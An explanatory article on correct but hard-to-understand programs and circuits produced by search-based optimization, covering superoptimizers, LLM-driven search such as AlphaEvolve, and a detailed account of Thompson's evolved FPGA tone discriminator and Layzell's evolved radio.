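# Correct but illegible solutions from search-based program optimization

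## What is a correct but illegible program?

Search-based program optimization produces computer programs and electronic circuits without anyone designing them by hand. A computer generates many candidates, an automatic procedure scores each one, and the search keeps the best or builds new candidates from them. Engineers and researchers have used it since the 1980s to shorten machine code, design circuits and find better algorithms. The result can do exactly what they asked for even though they can't explain how it works. Well-known examples include the short machine-code sequences that Henry Massalin's superoptimizer found in 1987, the tone-detecting circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s, and the constructions found by AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system built on language models.

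Some correct but illegible programs are much better understood than others, although people often say that nobody understands them. Telling them apart requires a few definitions and one small example.

### One function in four forms

The example is the expression x AND (x − 1). A computer holds a whole number as a row of bits, and AND compares two rows position by position, giving 1 only where both have a 1. For x = 12:

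```
x              1100   (12)
x − 1          1011   (11)
x AND (x − 1)  1000   (8)
```

For every nonzero x, x AND (x − 1) clears the lowest 1 in x and leaves the other bits unchanged. If x ends in a 1, subtracting 1 changes only that bit, to 0. If x ends in zeros, the subtraction borrows, which turns those zeros into 1s and the lowest 1 into a 0. In both cases, x and x − 1 have the same bits above the lowest 1 and different bits from there down, so AND keeps the upper bits and sets the rest to 0. When x is 0, there is no 1 to clear and the result is 0. *Hacker's Delight*, Henry Warren's handbook of such formulas (InformIT carries a chapter), notes that the result can be used to test whether x is zero or a power of two, since it is zero only in those cases.

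*Learning to superoptimize programs* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) shows this function in four forms. One is two lines of C. Another is the unoptimized compiler output for those lines, eleven instructions that mostly move the number in and out of memory. The shortest is a single instruction and a return, since some processors have an instruction that computes this function.

The remaining form came from a random search that scored programs on correctness and ignored speed. It also has eleven instructions, including a bit rotation, a subtraction of 3 and a multiplication by a register unrelated to the task. Tracing it takes only a few minutes, even though it looks like noise. The first instruction is the special-purpose one, and it puts the answer in a spare register. The tenth copies the answer to where the caller expects it if a certain processor flag is on. The eight in between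 don't use or change the answer. Some of them have no effect, and the others compute zero minus zero in a roundabout way, which always turns the flag on, so the copy always happens.

### The search loop

All the methods run the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, and selecting which to keep, and they stop when time runs out or the score is good enough. The automatic procedure that scores candidates is called the evaluator or, in evolutionary methods, the fitness function. Properties that the evaluator doesn't measure can't influence which candidates are kept, and evaluators seldom measure whether a person could read the program. Three families of methods carry out the steps of this loop differently.

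The first family searches directly over machine instructions. A superoptimizer looks for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence that computes a given function. Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, did this exhaustively by generating every sequence of length one, then every sequence of length two, and so on, until one matched the function. With 100 possible instructions, the number of sequences grows from 10,000 at length two to 10^24 at length twelve. Massalin reached sequences of about a dozen instructions by using only a small part of the instruction set.

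*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) uses a random walk instead of an exhaustive search. At each step, the tool changes an instruction or one of its operands, or swaps two instructions, and scores the result on correctness and speed. It always accepts a better program and sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows, so that the walk doesn't get stuck at a program that no small change improves. During the search, the tool measures correctness by counting wrong output bits over a set of test inputs, which lets it distinguish outputs that are nearly right from those that are far off. This count can mislead when a program is wrong by only a few bits but is no closer to a solution. If the task is to round a number up to the next power of two, a program that always returns zero gets just one bit wrong per test, but Schkufza and colleagues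 point out that it is completely wrong and contains nothing a correct program could use.

Evolutionary algorithms form the second family. They keep a population of candidates, make small random changes to them, often combine parts of two, and use the better-scoring ones to produce the next generation. A candidate can be anything that a string of symbols can describe. In Thompson's experiment, it was the configuration bits of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and wiring depend on the bits loaded into it. The search doesn't require a reason for any change, and it doesn't produce one.

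In the third family, a language model writes the variations. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a generator and an evaluator. The generator is a language model that reads some of the better programs found so far and proposes edits to them. The evaluator, usually supplied by the user, is fixed code that runs each new program and returns a number. The user also provides a description of the problem in ordinary language and a starting program, which is typically naive (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). A run repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times (*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, 2026).

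In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) find the same four stages in every existing system of this kind: storing candidates, choosing parents with a preference for high scores, editing them, and evaluating the results. Many systems also split the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, to keep the candidates diverse. For legibility, the important difference from older evolutionary search is the edit. A random mutation has no purpose, whereas a language model bases its edit on some reasoning about the parent program and often adds a note explaining why it made the change.

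### What "correct" means

A program is correct if it meets its specification, a statement of what the program or circuit must do and under which conditions. *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (Angius, Primiero and Turner, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates specifications from models by what people revise when there is a mismatch. They revise a model to match the system it describes, but they revise a program to match its specification. In practice, they sometimes revise the specification as well, once it turns out to be impossible or not what the client wanted. ACCU's *Quality Matters* quotes the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer's principle that correctness is a relative notion, meaningless without a specification.

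A superoptimizer's specification is the program it has to replace. Schkufza and colleagues count two instruction sequences as equal if, whenever they start with the same inputs, they leave the same values in the "live outputs", meaning the registers and memory that later code will read. Whether a sequence is correct therefore depends on the code that follows it. The cluttered eleven-instruction version of x AND (x − 1), for example, overwrites several registers besides the one that holds the answer, so it is correct only if no later code needs the values those registers held.

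A correct program can still be the wrong one if its specification misses what people wanted. Microsoft Research (2026) calls this mismatch the intent gap and notes that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is right. That judgement takes time. The specialists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months discovering constraints they had not known to write down until AlphaEvolve's early results violated their expectations.

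A test runs the program on some inputs and compares what comes out with what the specification requires. Edsger Dijkstra's old remark, which Angius and colleagues repeat, is that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. There is one exception. A function of a single 32-bit number has 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, a modern computer can try them all, and a test of every input settles the matter. With two 64-bit inputs there are about 3.4 × 10^38 cases and the option disappears. Most testing is in any event far thinner than that. For the signum function, which returns 1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of a number, Massalin tried the integers from −1024 to 1024, or about one 32-bit input in two million. (The program that passed was in fact correct.)

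A proof covers every input at once, by reasoning about the program instead of running it. The argument about borrowing is an informal proof that x AND (x − 1) clears the lowest 1. Proofs about programs take two main forms. An equivalence check compares two programs and either proves that they always agree or produces an input on which they differ. In a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI system writes the specification and the argument in a formal language, and a small trusted program verifies each step. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), the proved code always satisfies the specification, even in odd cases that nobody thought to test. The proof does not establish that the specification matches what people intended, so *Asking the Right Question* (2026) concludes that people must still check whether the formal statement is the one they meant.

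### Three separate questions

A program raises three separate questions: whether it meets its specification, why it works, and under what conditions it will keep working. Answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others, though discussions of strange programs found by search often treat them as a single question.

An equivalence check on the cluttered eleven instructions would return only a yes. Someone who had just that answer would not learn that the flag is always on, and could not explain the code to a colleague. Richard De Millo and co-authors made a similar complaint about proofs of program correctness in 1979. As Angius and colleagues summarise the argument, these proofs tend to be long and cumbersome, and a reader who finishes one may still not see why the conclusion holds. The informal proof about borrowing happens to explain the code as well, as proofs of small examples sometimes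 do.

A rising score doesn't show what improved the program. It could reflect a new algorithm, but it could equally reflect retuned constants, a recombination of ideas the model already had, or a fit to quirks of the evaluator. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 language-model searches containing 10,672 distinct programs to find the source of the gains. About 30% of the lines of code added during the searches were byte-for-byte identical to lines that the same search had deleted earlier. A note attached to an edit records what the model was trying to do, but a separate test is needed to show whether that raised the score.

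The conditions under which a program is correct matter most when its behavior depends on the physical hardware. A proof about a program assumes that the machine carries out its instructions, and the philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that deduction cannot guarantee this for a real device. Thompson's circuit did its job on the chip where it evolved, but worked less well on another chip of the same type. A design's operating envelope is the range of conditions, such as temperature, supply voltage or individual chip, in which someone has shown that it works. Software has a milder version of this problem. For example, the one-instruction form of x AND (x − 1) fails on a processor that lacks the instruction.

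Knowing why a program works helps to predict which inputs it will work on. The explanation of why x AND (x − 1) works involves only binary subtraction, so it holds for binary numbers of any length. Four billion successful tests on 32-bit numbers would not justify that conclusion by themselves.

### Four degrees of legibility

A program or circuit is legible when a competent person can follow why it works. Legibility depends on the program's text rather than the function it computes. It is a matter of degree, and four degrees are enough to classify the cases.

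Some code is readable at once. Any programmer will see the purpose of a loop that scans the bits of x from the right and sets the first 1 to 0. The loop computes the same result as x AND (x − 1).

Other code is *surprising but explicable in minutes*. The expression x AND (x − 1) is in this category for anyone who has not seen it before, and so is the cluttered version, though it takes some patient tracing. Massalin called the logic of the four-instruction signum program "convoluted" but explained all of it in one paragraph. An even smaller example, in one of Schkufza and colleagues' best results, is an instruction that copies a register onto itself. It looks useless, but on that processor the copy also clears the upper half of the larger register containing it, which the program requires.

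Other results are *explained after days or years of work*. AlphaEvolve found a small Kakeya set (a set of points containing a line in every direction) in a four-dimensional space over a finite field. Georgiev and colleagues gave the construction to Deep Think, another Google system, which produced a proof revealing a connection with elliptic curves. This connection explained an unusual exponent of 3/2 in the formula for the set's size. The mathematicians then had to check the proof by hand.

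The last kind of result is *still partly unexplained*. For example, the people who analysed Thompson's circuit could explain most of its behaviour, but not the physical effect central to its timing.

A result's legibility can change as people work on it, so a report that "nobody understands it" should say when it was made, who had tried, and for how long. Sometimes the claim means that specialists worked hard on the program and could not understand one component. Often it seems to mean only that nobody has studied the code. Liang and colleagues showed eight engineers and researchers, all fluent readers of code, a finished search containing 50 programs. One participant complained of having plenty of information but none that helped. A co-author of the study, who had used such tools extensively, had stopped reading the programs directly and was pasting them into ChatGPT to ask what the idea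 was.

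## How did Thompson's evolved circuit work?

Thompson's tone discriminator distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. By 1999, Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, had explained most of how the circuit worked, but it is still the usual example of a working design that nobody understands. That description was fair in 1997, when Thompson reported the experiment in detail in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, and many popular accounts still repeat it.

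### The task and the chip

The circuit's single input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Its single output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. Thompson chose the task as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing. He noted that a circuit like this could also decode data sent down a telephone line as changes in frequency.

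Thompson gave the circuit no clock, which would have made the task easy by letting it count the ticks in each cycle of the input. He also gave it no resistor and capacitor, which would have worked because the time a capacitor takes to charge gives something to compare the input with. The circuit had only logic cells that react in a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second to complete one cycle. *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, Taubes's profile of Thompson for *Discover* magazine, compares this to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch, and without counting. Many people told Thompson the task couldn't be done.

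The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with a 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and contains a function unit, which can compute any logical function of two inputs. The function unit can also act as a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals depending on a third. Each of the cell's four outputs carries either the function unit's result or a signal that came in from another side. A signal can therefore cross a cell without passing through its function unit. This mattered later when Thompson tried to work out what each cell was for.

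Thompson gave the search a 10 by 10 corner of the grid and set the unused cells to produce constant values. Eighteen configuration bits described each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. There are about 10^542 such strings. The search could try any of them without damaging the chip, because the chip's internal connections run in only one direction and two outputs can never be connected to each other.

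Thompson used a fairly ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a population of 50, starting from random bit strings. The best circuit in each generation went into the next one unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring of parents chosen by rank, and the top circuit had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. In 70% of cases the algorithm joined the first part of one parent's string to the last part of another's. It then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. Unusually, every candidate ran on the real chip. A simulation would have contained only the behaviour its programmers had put in, and Thompson wanted the search to be able to use whatever the silicon did.

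### How the evaluator scored a circuit

To score a candidate, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in a random order and without gaps. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone, which gave a reading proportional to the average voltage. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the score was the difference between the readings for the two frequencies:

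```
score = | k1 × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings)
        − k2 × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

k1 = 1/30730.746      k2 = 1/30527.973
```

The two constants differ by less than 1%, but the search failed without that difference. A circuit that simply connects its input to its output should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at either frequency and so has the same average voltage for both tones. In practice, the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies. With both constants set to 1, this useless circuit got a small positive score, and the search got stuck on it. Thompson measured the discrepancy and chose constants that brought the score back to zero.

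The evaluator also had to reward very small improvements. In earlier experiments it had registered only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a 1, and those runs made no progress. Averaging the voltage allowed a circuit with a slight preference for one tone to score higher than the others. Taking the absolute value of the difference in the formula also helped, because the circuit could go high for either tone. Thompson reasoned that the more solutions there are, the easier they are to find.

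Each evaluation took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 evaluations each come to about two weeks. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson was also working on another project.

### From random strings to a working circuit

An oscilloscope attached to the output showed what the best circuit was doing as the run went on.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
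|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | mostly 5 V, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost perfectly steady 5 V | not yet steady |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with a strange waveform | mostly low, with a strange waveform |
| 2,800 | 0 V | 5 V, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 V, apart from rare spikes | 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
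| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best of them scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. By generation 1,100 the output for the 1 kHz tone was almost right, but 300 generations later the search had replaced that circuit with a messier one that responded to both tones. Some time before generation 2,800 the output also reversed, becoming low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The last visible spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run for about a thousand more generations, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

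Thompson wrote that the waveforms partway through the run would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its output usually goes all the way to high or low, and engineers treat those two extremes as 1 and 0. This works only if they follow certain rules, mainly about feedback, in which a gate's output comes back and affects its own input. Designers let feedback act only at particular moments, after the gates have had time to settle. Thompson's experiment imposed no such rule. The cells in his evolved circuit fed back into one another continuously, and their voltages could take intermediate values, so it was an analogue circuit made from digital parts.

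### Which cells mattered

The final circuit was a tangle of feedback loops with no obvious division into parts. Thompson first traced every path through the wires and cells that could reach the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path.

That still didn't show which cells the circuit needed, so he wrote a program to find out by "clamping" cells, which meant fixing the output of a cell's function unit at a constant 0 or 1. The program clamped a cell at random and scored the circuit again, with longer tests than the search had used so that small losses would show up. It released the cell if the score fell and otherwise left it clamped, then moved on to another, building up the largest set of cells it could clamp at once without lowering the score.

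In the top-left corner, clamping any one cell lowered the score by too little for the program to detect, but clamping them all made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson handled those cells manually, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp to check for occasional spikes.

Thirty-two cells were left. Some of these, which Thompson shaded grey in his diagram, had no wired path to the output, but the circuit got worse when he clamped them. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner only added stray pulses to the output or slightly delayed its response when the tone changed. But clamping the function unit of a grey cell at the bottom right badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no neighbour used that unit's result. Two active signals did pass through the cell on their way elsewhere.

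In 1997 Thompson could only guess how the grey cells affected the rest of the circuit. He suggested that they disturbed their immediate neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage or current in one component affects another without a wire between them. Taubes, who interviewed him before the second study, lists the silicon underneath the circuit as a third possibility and calls electromagnetic coupling the most likely.

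The circuit used 32 cells, though retellings often say 37. Taubes reports that Thompson could hold the other 68 of the 100 cells constant without affecting the circuit. The figure of 37 probably comes from Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997), a *New Scientist* article saying that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no connection to the output. Those five, the grey cells, were already among the 32, but Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) and Christ's College, Cambridge's *The Descent Of The Man-Made* add them again to get 37. *On the Origin of Circuits* also says that disabling any one of the five destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart, whereas Thompson describes severe damage from only one.

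Thirty-two cells is very few for this job. Thompson told Taubes that a human design would have needed 10 to 100 times as many, or else a clock. He was more careful in the paper. There he called it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, but admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

### Temperature and other parts of the chip

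The search had tested circuits on only two frequencies, at whatever temperature the laboratory was. Thompson then measured the final circuit's output over a wider range of frequencies. With the chip's case at 31.2°C, in the middle of the range it had experienced during the run, the output stayed at 5 volts for all tested frequencies above about 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for all those below about 1.6 kHz. Between these limits, it switched rapidly between the two voltages and was at 0 volts more of the time as the frequency fell. Both target frequencies were well outside this intermediate range.

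Heating the chip raised the frequency that divided the circuit's two responses, and cooling lowered it. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C by putting a 60-watt light bulb beside it, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cold, breezy evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped briefly to 5 volts. This did not surprise Thompson, because the circuit had no clock and its only reference for time was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

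The circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10°C, the same range the population had experienced during the search. This is very narrow for electronics; Davidson gives −20°C to 80°C as typical for a conventional microprocessor. Taubes's statement that Thompson's circuits stopped working if the temperature changed by "a few degrees" is too strong for this circuit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, is closer when it says that the circuit evolved to work only in the laboratory's temperature conditions, although the circuit became unreliable gradually outside them.

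Thompson also tested how much the circuit depended on the patch of silicon where it had evolved. Cells that are meant to be identical differ slightly in their delays and electrical properties, and the circuit might have come to rely on those differences. He loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old region lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region, the search had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the circuit that had been best in the new region got worse, but another one already worked perfectly.

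The search had needed about 4,100 generations to reach clean behaviour the first time, so a circuit that depended on a rare flaw in the silicon would hardly have recovered so fast. It seems more likely that the basic mechanism worked in both places and only its fine adjustment depended on the location. Taubes writes that a circuit moved to another chip "wouldn't work", but the later study reports only that this circuit's performance degraded.

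The circuit had been shown to work in only one region of one chip, at case temperatures from about 26°C to 36°C. The score did not reward circuits for working under any other conditions. To fix this, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

### Taking the circuit apart

"I don't have the faintest idea how it works," Thompson told Davidson in 1997. He suspected that the circuit's feedback loops made altered and delayed copies of the input, which then interfered with the original in a way that depended on its frequency. To check, he needed to measure voltages inside the circuit, but the FPGA gave him only digital readings. Layzell was already building a board that would let them measure every component with analogue instruments.

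The two published their analysis in 1999. They wanted to know whether an engineer could safely use such a strange circuit, and they didn't think this required a full explanation of it. Understanding a machine usually means knowing what each part does, but an evolved circuit may not have parts with separate jobs. So they asked narrower questions, such as whether the circuit might run well for months and then suddenly fail.

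Some of their methods were closer to neuroscience than to electronic engineering. They would learn little from watching the circuit do its normal job, because any circuit that met the specification would look much the same from outside. They had to look inside it or put it in unusual conditions, for example by changing the input signal, the temperature or the supply voltage, or by replacing part of the circuit. They could also simulate it, or rebuild it from separate components so that they could measure every signal. Power consumption and stray radio emissions would reveal activity that was hard to measure directly. The evolutionary run could also provide evidence, because the circuit's ancestors, or slightly different circuits in the same population, might show the same mechanism in a cruder form.

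Their first clue was that, at frequencies between the two tones, the output switched between fully high and fully low rather than hovering in between. This suggested that some of the circuit might be behaving digitally. They redrew the configuration as a diagram of ordinary logic gates, provisionally treating every cell as a gate. The diagram had three parts, which they labelled A, B and C, with several feedback loops among them.

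The loops in A and B operated only while the input was low. In some gates, a certain value on one input fixes the output regardless of the other input. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever either input is 0. In this circuit, a high input set off a chain of such fixed values that broke every loop in A and B. All the gates in those two parts settled within 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and didn't change again until the input went low.

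Part C also contained a loop, built around a multiplexer. While B was in its settled state, the multiplexer passed its output back to itself after a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. The signal was inverted an even number of times around the loop, so it came back unchanged. A loop like this can oscillate for a while, but it is most stable when it holds its value. The output of the whole circuit came from part C.

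### A measurement with nothing moving

Thompson and Layzell next found that the output changed only as the input fell from high to low. The circuit also handled single pulses correctly, though the search had never used them. A short high pulse sent the output high, and more short pulses left it there, until one long pulse sent it low again. The length of the low stretches between pulses made no difference, and even 200 nanoseconds of low input on each side of a pulse was enough. The circuit was responding to how long each pulse stayed high, which is about 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the 1 kHz tone and 50 for the 10 kHz tone.

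The output reached its correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. According to the logic diagram, A and B had not switched for almost the entire pulse, and the output showed that C had not switched either. The long pulse lasts 25,000 times as long as the gates take to settle. Somehow the output depended on the length of a period in which no gate had switched.

The two researchers called this astonishing and tried hard to prove themselves wrong. They measured the chip's power consumption, which should rise whenever voltages inside it are changing, and found that it returned to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still distinguishing the pulses, and saw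 no activity during a pulse. Extremely brief pulses could still have been circulating in the loops, too short to reach the pin, so they designed a small detector from two of the FPGA's own cells to look for them on the chip. It detected none.

These results ruled out Thompson's 1997 idea that delayed copies of the input were interfering with one another, because the circuit had no moving signals.

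Thompson and Layzell next simulated the circuit with many combinations of time delays and stray capacitances (charge that wires and transistors store unintentionally), but the simulated circuit never told the tones apart. The simulation did confirm that the gates settle within a few tens of nanoseconds. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying the way the FPGA makes its gates and matching the relative delays. That version failed too, and it was also inactive during a pulse. Neither the logic diagram nor the physical copy had captured how the original circuit registered the length of a pulse.

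To help locate it, the researchers went back through the run to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its parent always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations had changed only things that should have had no logical effect, such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use. The feedback loops were also the same in both circuits, which was further evidence against circulating pulses.

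Part A of the final circuit produced similar oscillations, and with that the researchers could follow nearly everything that happens in one pulse:

1. The input goes high. Within 20 nanoseconds A and B settle, while C holds the previous output.
2. The input stays high for 50 or 500 microseconds. No gate switches, but some physical property of the chip comes to differ according to how much time has passed.
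3. The input goes low, which frees the loops in A. They start to oscillate, and the pattern depends on what happened in the previous step.
4. B and C use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation to set the output high or low. C then holds the output steady, even while the rest of the circuit goes on oscillating.

They understood the last step well enough to reproduce it in simulation, but they couldn't explain the second step. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, leaving A in a slightly different starting state, but said they could not be sure. They had ruled out most of the alternatives, including signals circulating in the loops, the chip warming itself up, and metastability, in which a circuit element stays between 0 and 1 for a time before settling.

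### The grey cells again

The analysis also explained the grey cells, which were fine-tuning the timing of signals from A. How B and C read the oscillation depends on exactly when those signals reach them, and every grey cell is on or beside the signals' path. When the researchers changed the delays on these paths in their simulation, the effect was similar to interfering with the grey cells on the chip. Their effect on timing also explains the bottom-right cell, whose function unit seemed to do nothing while two active signals ran through it.

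Damn Interesting attributes the influence of the disconnected cells to "magnetic flux", which neither paper mentions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* states as fact that the circuit used "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", which was one of Thompson's guesses in 1997. Such coupling may still explain how a cell can alter the delay on a neighbouring wire, since the 1999 analysis showed what the grey cells affected but did not identify the physical means. How the chip registers the length of a pulse is a separate, larger puzzle that arises elsewhere in the circuit.

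Finishing the explanation would have required more work on the same type of chip, which soon became difficult because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) point out in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that manufacturers also stopped documenting what each configuration bit does, which halted such experiments for years.

### Could it suddenly fail?

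Thompson and Layzell answered the question they cared about most despite the missing step. A circuit can fail in the long run because its surroundings change, for example in temperature, or because its components age. It can also fail without any such change. Some quite simple circuits behave normally for a long time and then abruptly switch to a different pattern, perhaps permanently. A five-second test of each candidate would almost never detect this, so the search could easily have produced such a circuit.

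Thompson and Layzell considered it highly unlikely that the circuit would suddenly fail after working normally for a long time. Every time the input goes high, it breaks the loops in A and B and forces the gates into a stable, predictable state. This happens a thousand times a second with a 1 kHz tone, and more often with the higher tone, so a disturbance in the loops has no time to build up. They could reach this conclusion without knowing what the chip was doing during step two.

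The argument is convincing for the logic but weaker for the unexplained effect, which by definition continues while the gates are still, so resetting the gates may not reset it. In the single-pulse tests, the circuit judged a pulse correctly with only 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side, so it seems to carry little over from one pulse to the next. However, if ageing slowly altered the unknown property, the dividing line between the two tones could drift, much as it did when the circuit was beside the light bulb.

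## What other evolved designs relied on unplanned physical effects?

Layzell built his evolvable motherboard to measure every part of an evolved circuit, and it was also used to evolve new circuits. Some of these were supposed to generate their own signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

### The evolved radio

The motherboard was a triangular grid of electronic switches with sockets for components. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that the switches could join the components in any combination, and that a computer could set up a new circuit in under a millisecond. Each switch was itself a semiconductor device that behaved like a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, so it could affect a circuit's behavior as well as connect its components.

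Layzell plugged in ten transistors, but no capacitors, and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Ordinary oscillators use a resistor and a capacitor for timing. Slower ones need larger capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them outside it at some expense. The search that produced the tone discriminator had already found a source of timing in the stray properties of its hardware.

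Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In Layzell's first attempts the evaluator rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, which gave the search nothing to start from. He then rewarded any output voltage, even noise:

```
if f > 60 Hz:   fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max)
                            × (f_target − |f_target − f|)
otherwise:      fitness = a
```

Here a is the average amplitude of the output and f is its average frequency, both over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, and k is a scaling constant. The last bracket is largest when f is 25 kHz, and the ratio of the lowest sampled frequency to the highest is largest when the signal is steady. The 60 Hz limit stopped circuits from scoring with the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

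Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Nobody had previously evolved an oscillator on real hardware that reached its target. How these circuits work is still unclear. When Layzell swapped the transistors for others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. His simulations of the circuits didn't oscillate, although they included all the stray capacitance he expected the real ones to contain. Bird and Layzell think the switches almost certainly play an important role, but an oscilloscope can reach only a switch's connections, not its internal circuitry.

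Other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On the oscilloscope, their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from the PCs in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds covered by the 20 samples to earn a good score.

A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial. An open switch still connected them to the rest of the circuit through a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate were similarly sensitive. If someone held a hand close to one, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

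Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) says it is unknown how the circuit "figured out" that a track would work as an aerial, and quotes Bird's guess that a single mutation was responsible. The formula helps explain the result. Its first term rewarded amplifiers from the start, and once an amplifier happened to be connected to a long track, a passing radio signal could earn it the reward from the second term too. The formula did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself. Layzell told Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a common problem in an original way.

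Bird and Layzell could explain the radios quite well, but the radios didn't perform the intended task. Nobody could explain the real oscillators, which did perform it, at least on the board where they evolved. Popular accounts seldom mention these oscillators.

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes an earlier experiment at Bell Labs in which circuits evolved on FPGAs appeared to match their target frequency but were really running at a multiple of it. The equipment sampled the signal too rarely, which made it look slower than it was, an error called "aliasing". Layzell's equipment prevented this error by converting frequency directly to a voltage, but the reward for amplitude still allowed the radios to evolve.

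### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

Like the radios, some circuits from Layzell's earlier experiments depended on something outside the board. They stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to watch them. The oscilloscope connected the circuit to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuit needed that path. Layzell confirmed this in a simulation, where the circuit worked once he added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope.

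Some of the evolved oscillators ran until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. A tiny disturbance got through the laboratory's good power supplies and extensive filtering and stopped the oscillation. When Layzell loaded the circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed to start if he set the switches in a different order from the original one. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit depended on an initial condition, such as an electric charge, that only one switching sequence left behind.

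Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that came to sense something its maker hadn't specified. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by increasing the current, which let more threads grow. The threads were also sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution, so any of these could influence which threads survived. In about half a day he trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

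All these cases have the same cause. When an evaluator measures real hardware, the score depends on the whole laboratory during the measurement, including the computers, the instruments and any charge left by the previous candidate. The search keeps whatever improves the score and has no information about which of these conditions will last.

### Repeating the experiments on modern chips

Experiments like Thompson's became possible again when hobbyists worked out what the configuration bits do on the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. They presented their results at a Hamburg conference in 2015. Whitley and colleagues used this chip for their experiments.

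Each of the FPGA's logic blocks has 864 configuration bits, compared with the 18 that Thompson used, so the experimenters had to restrict the search by letting each block take signals from at most two of its eight neighbours and compute a single logical function. The search used 96 blocks, close to Thompson's 100, and no clock.

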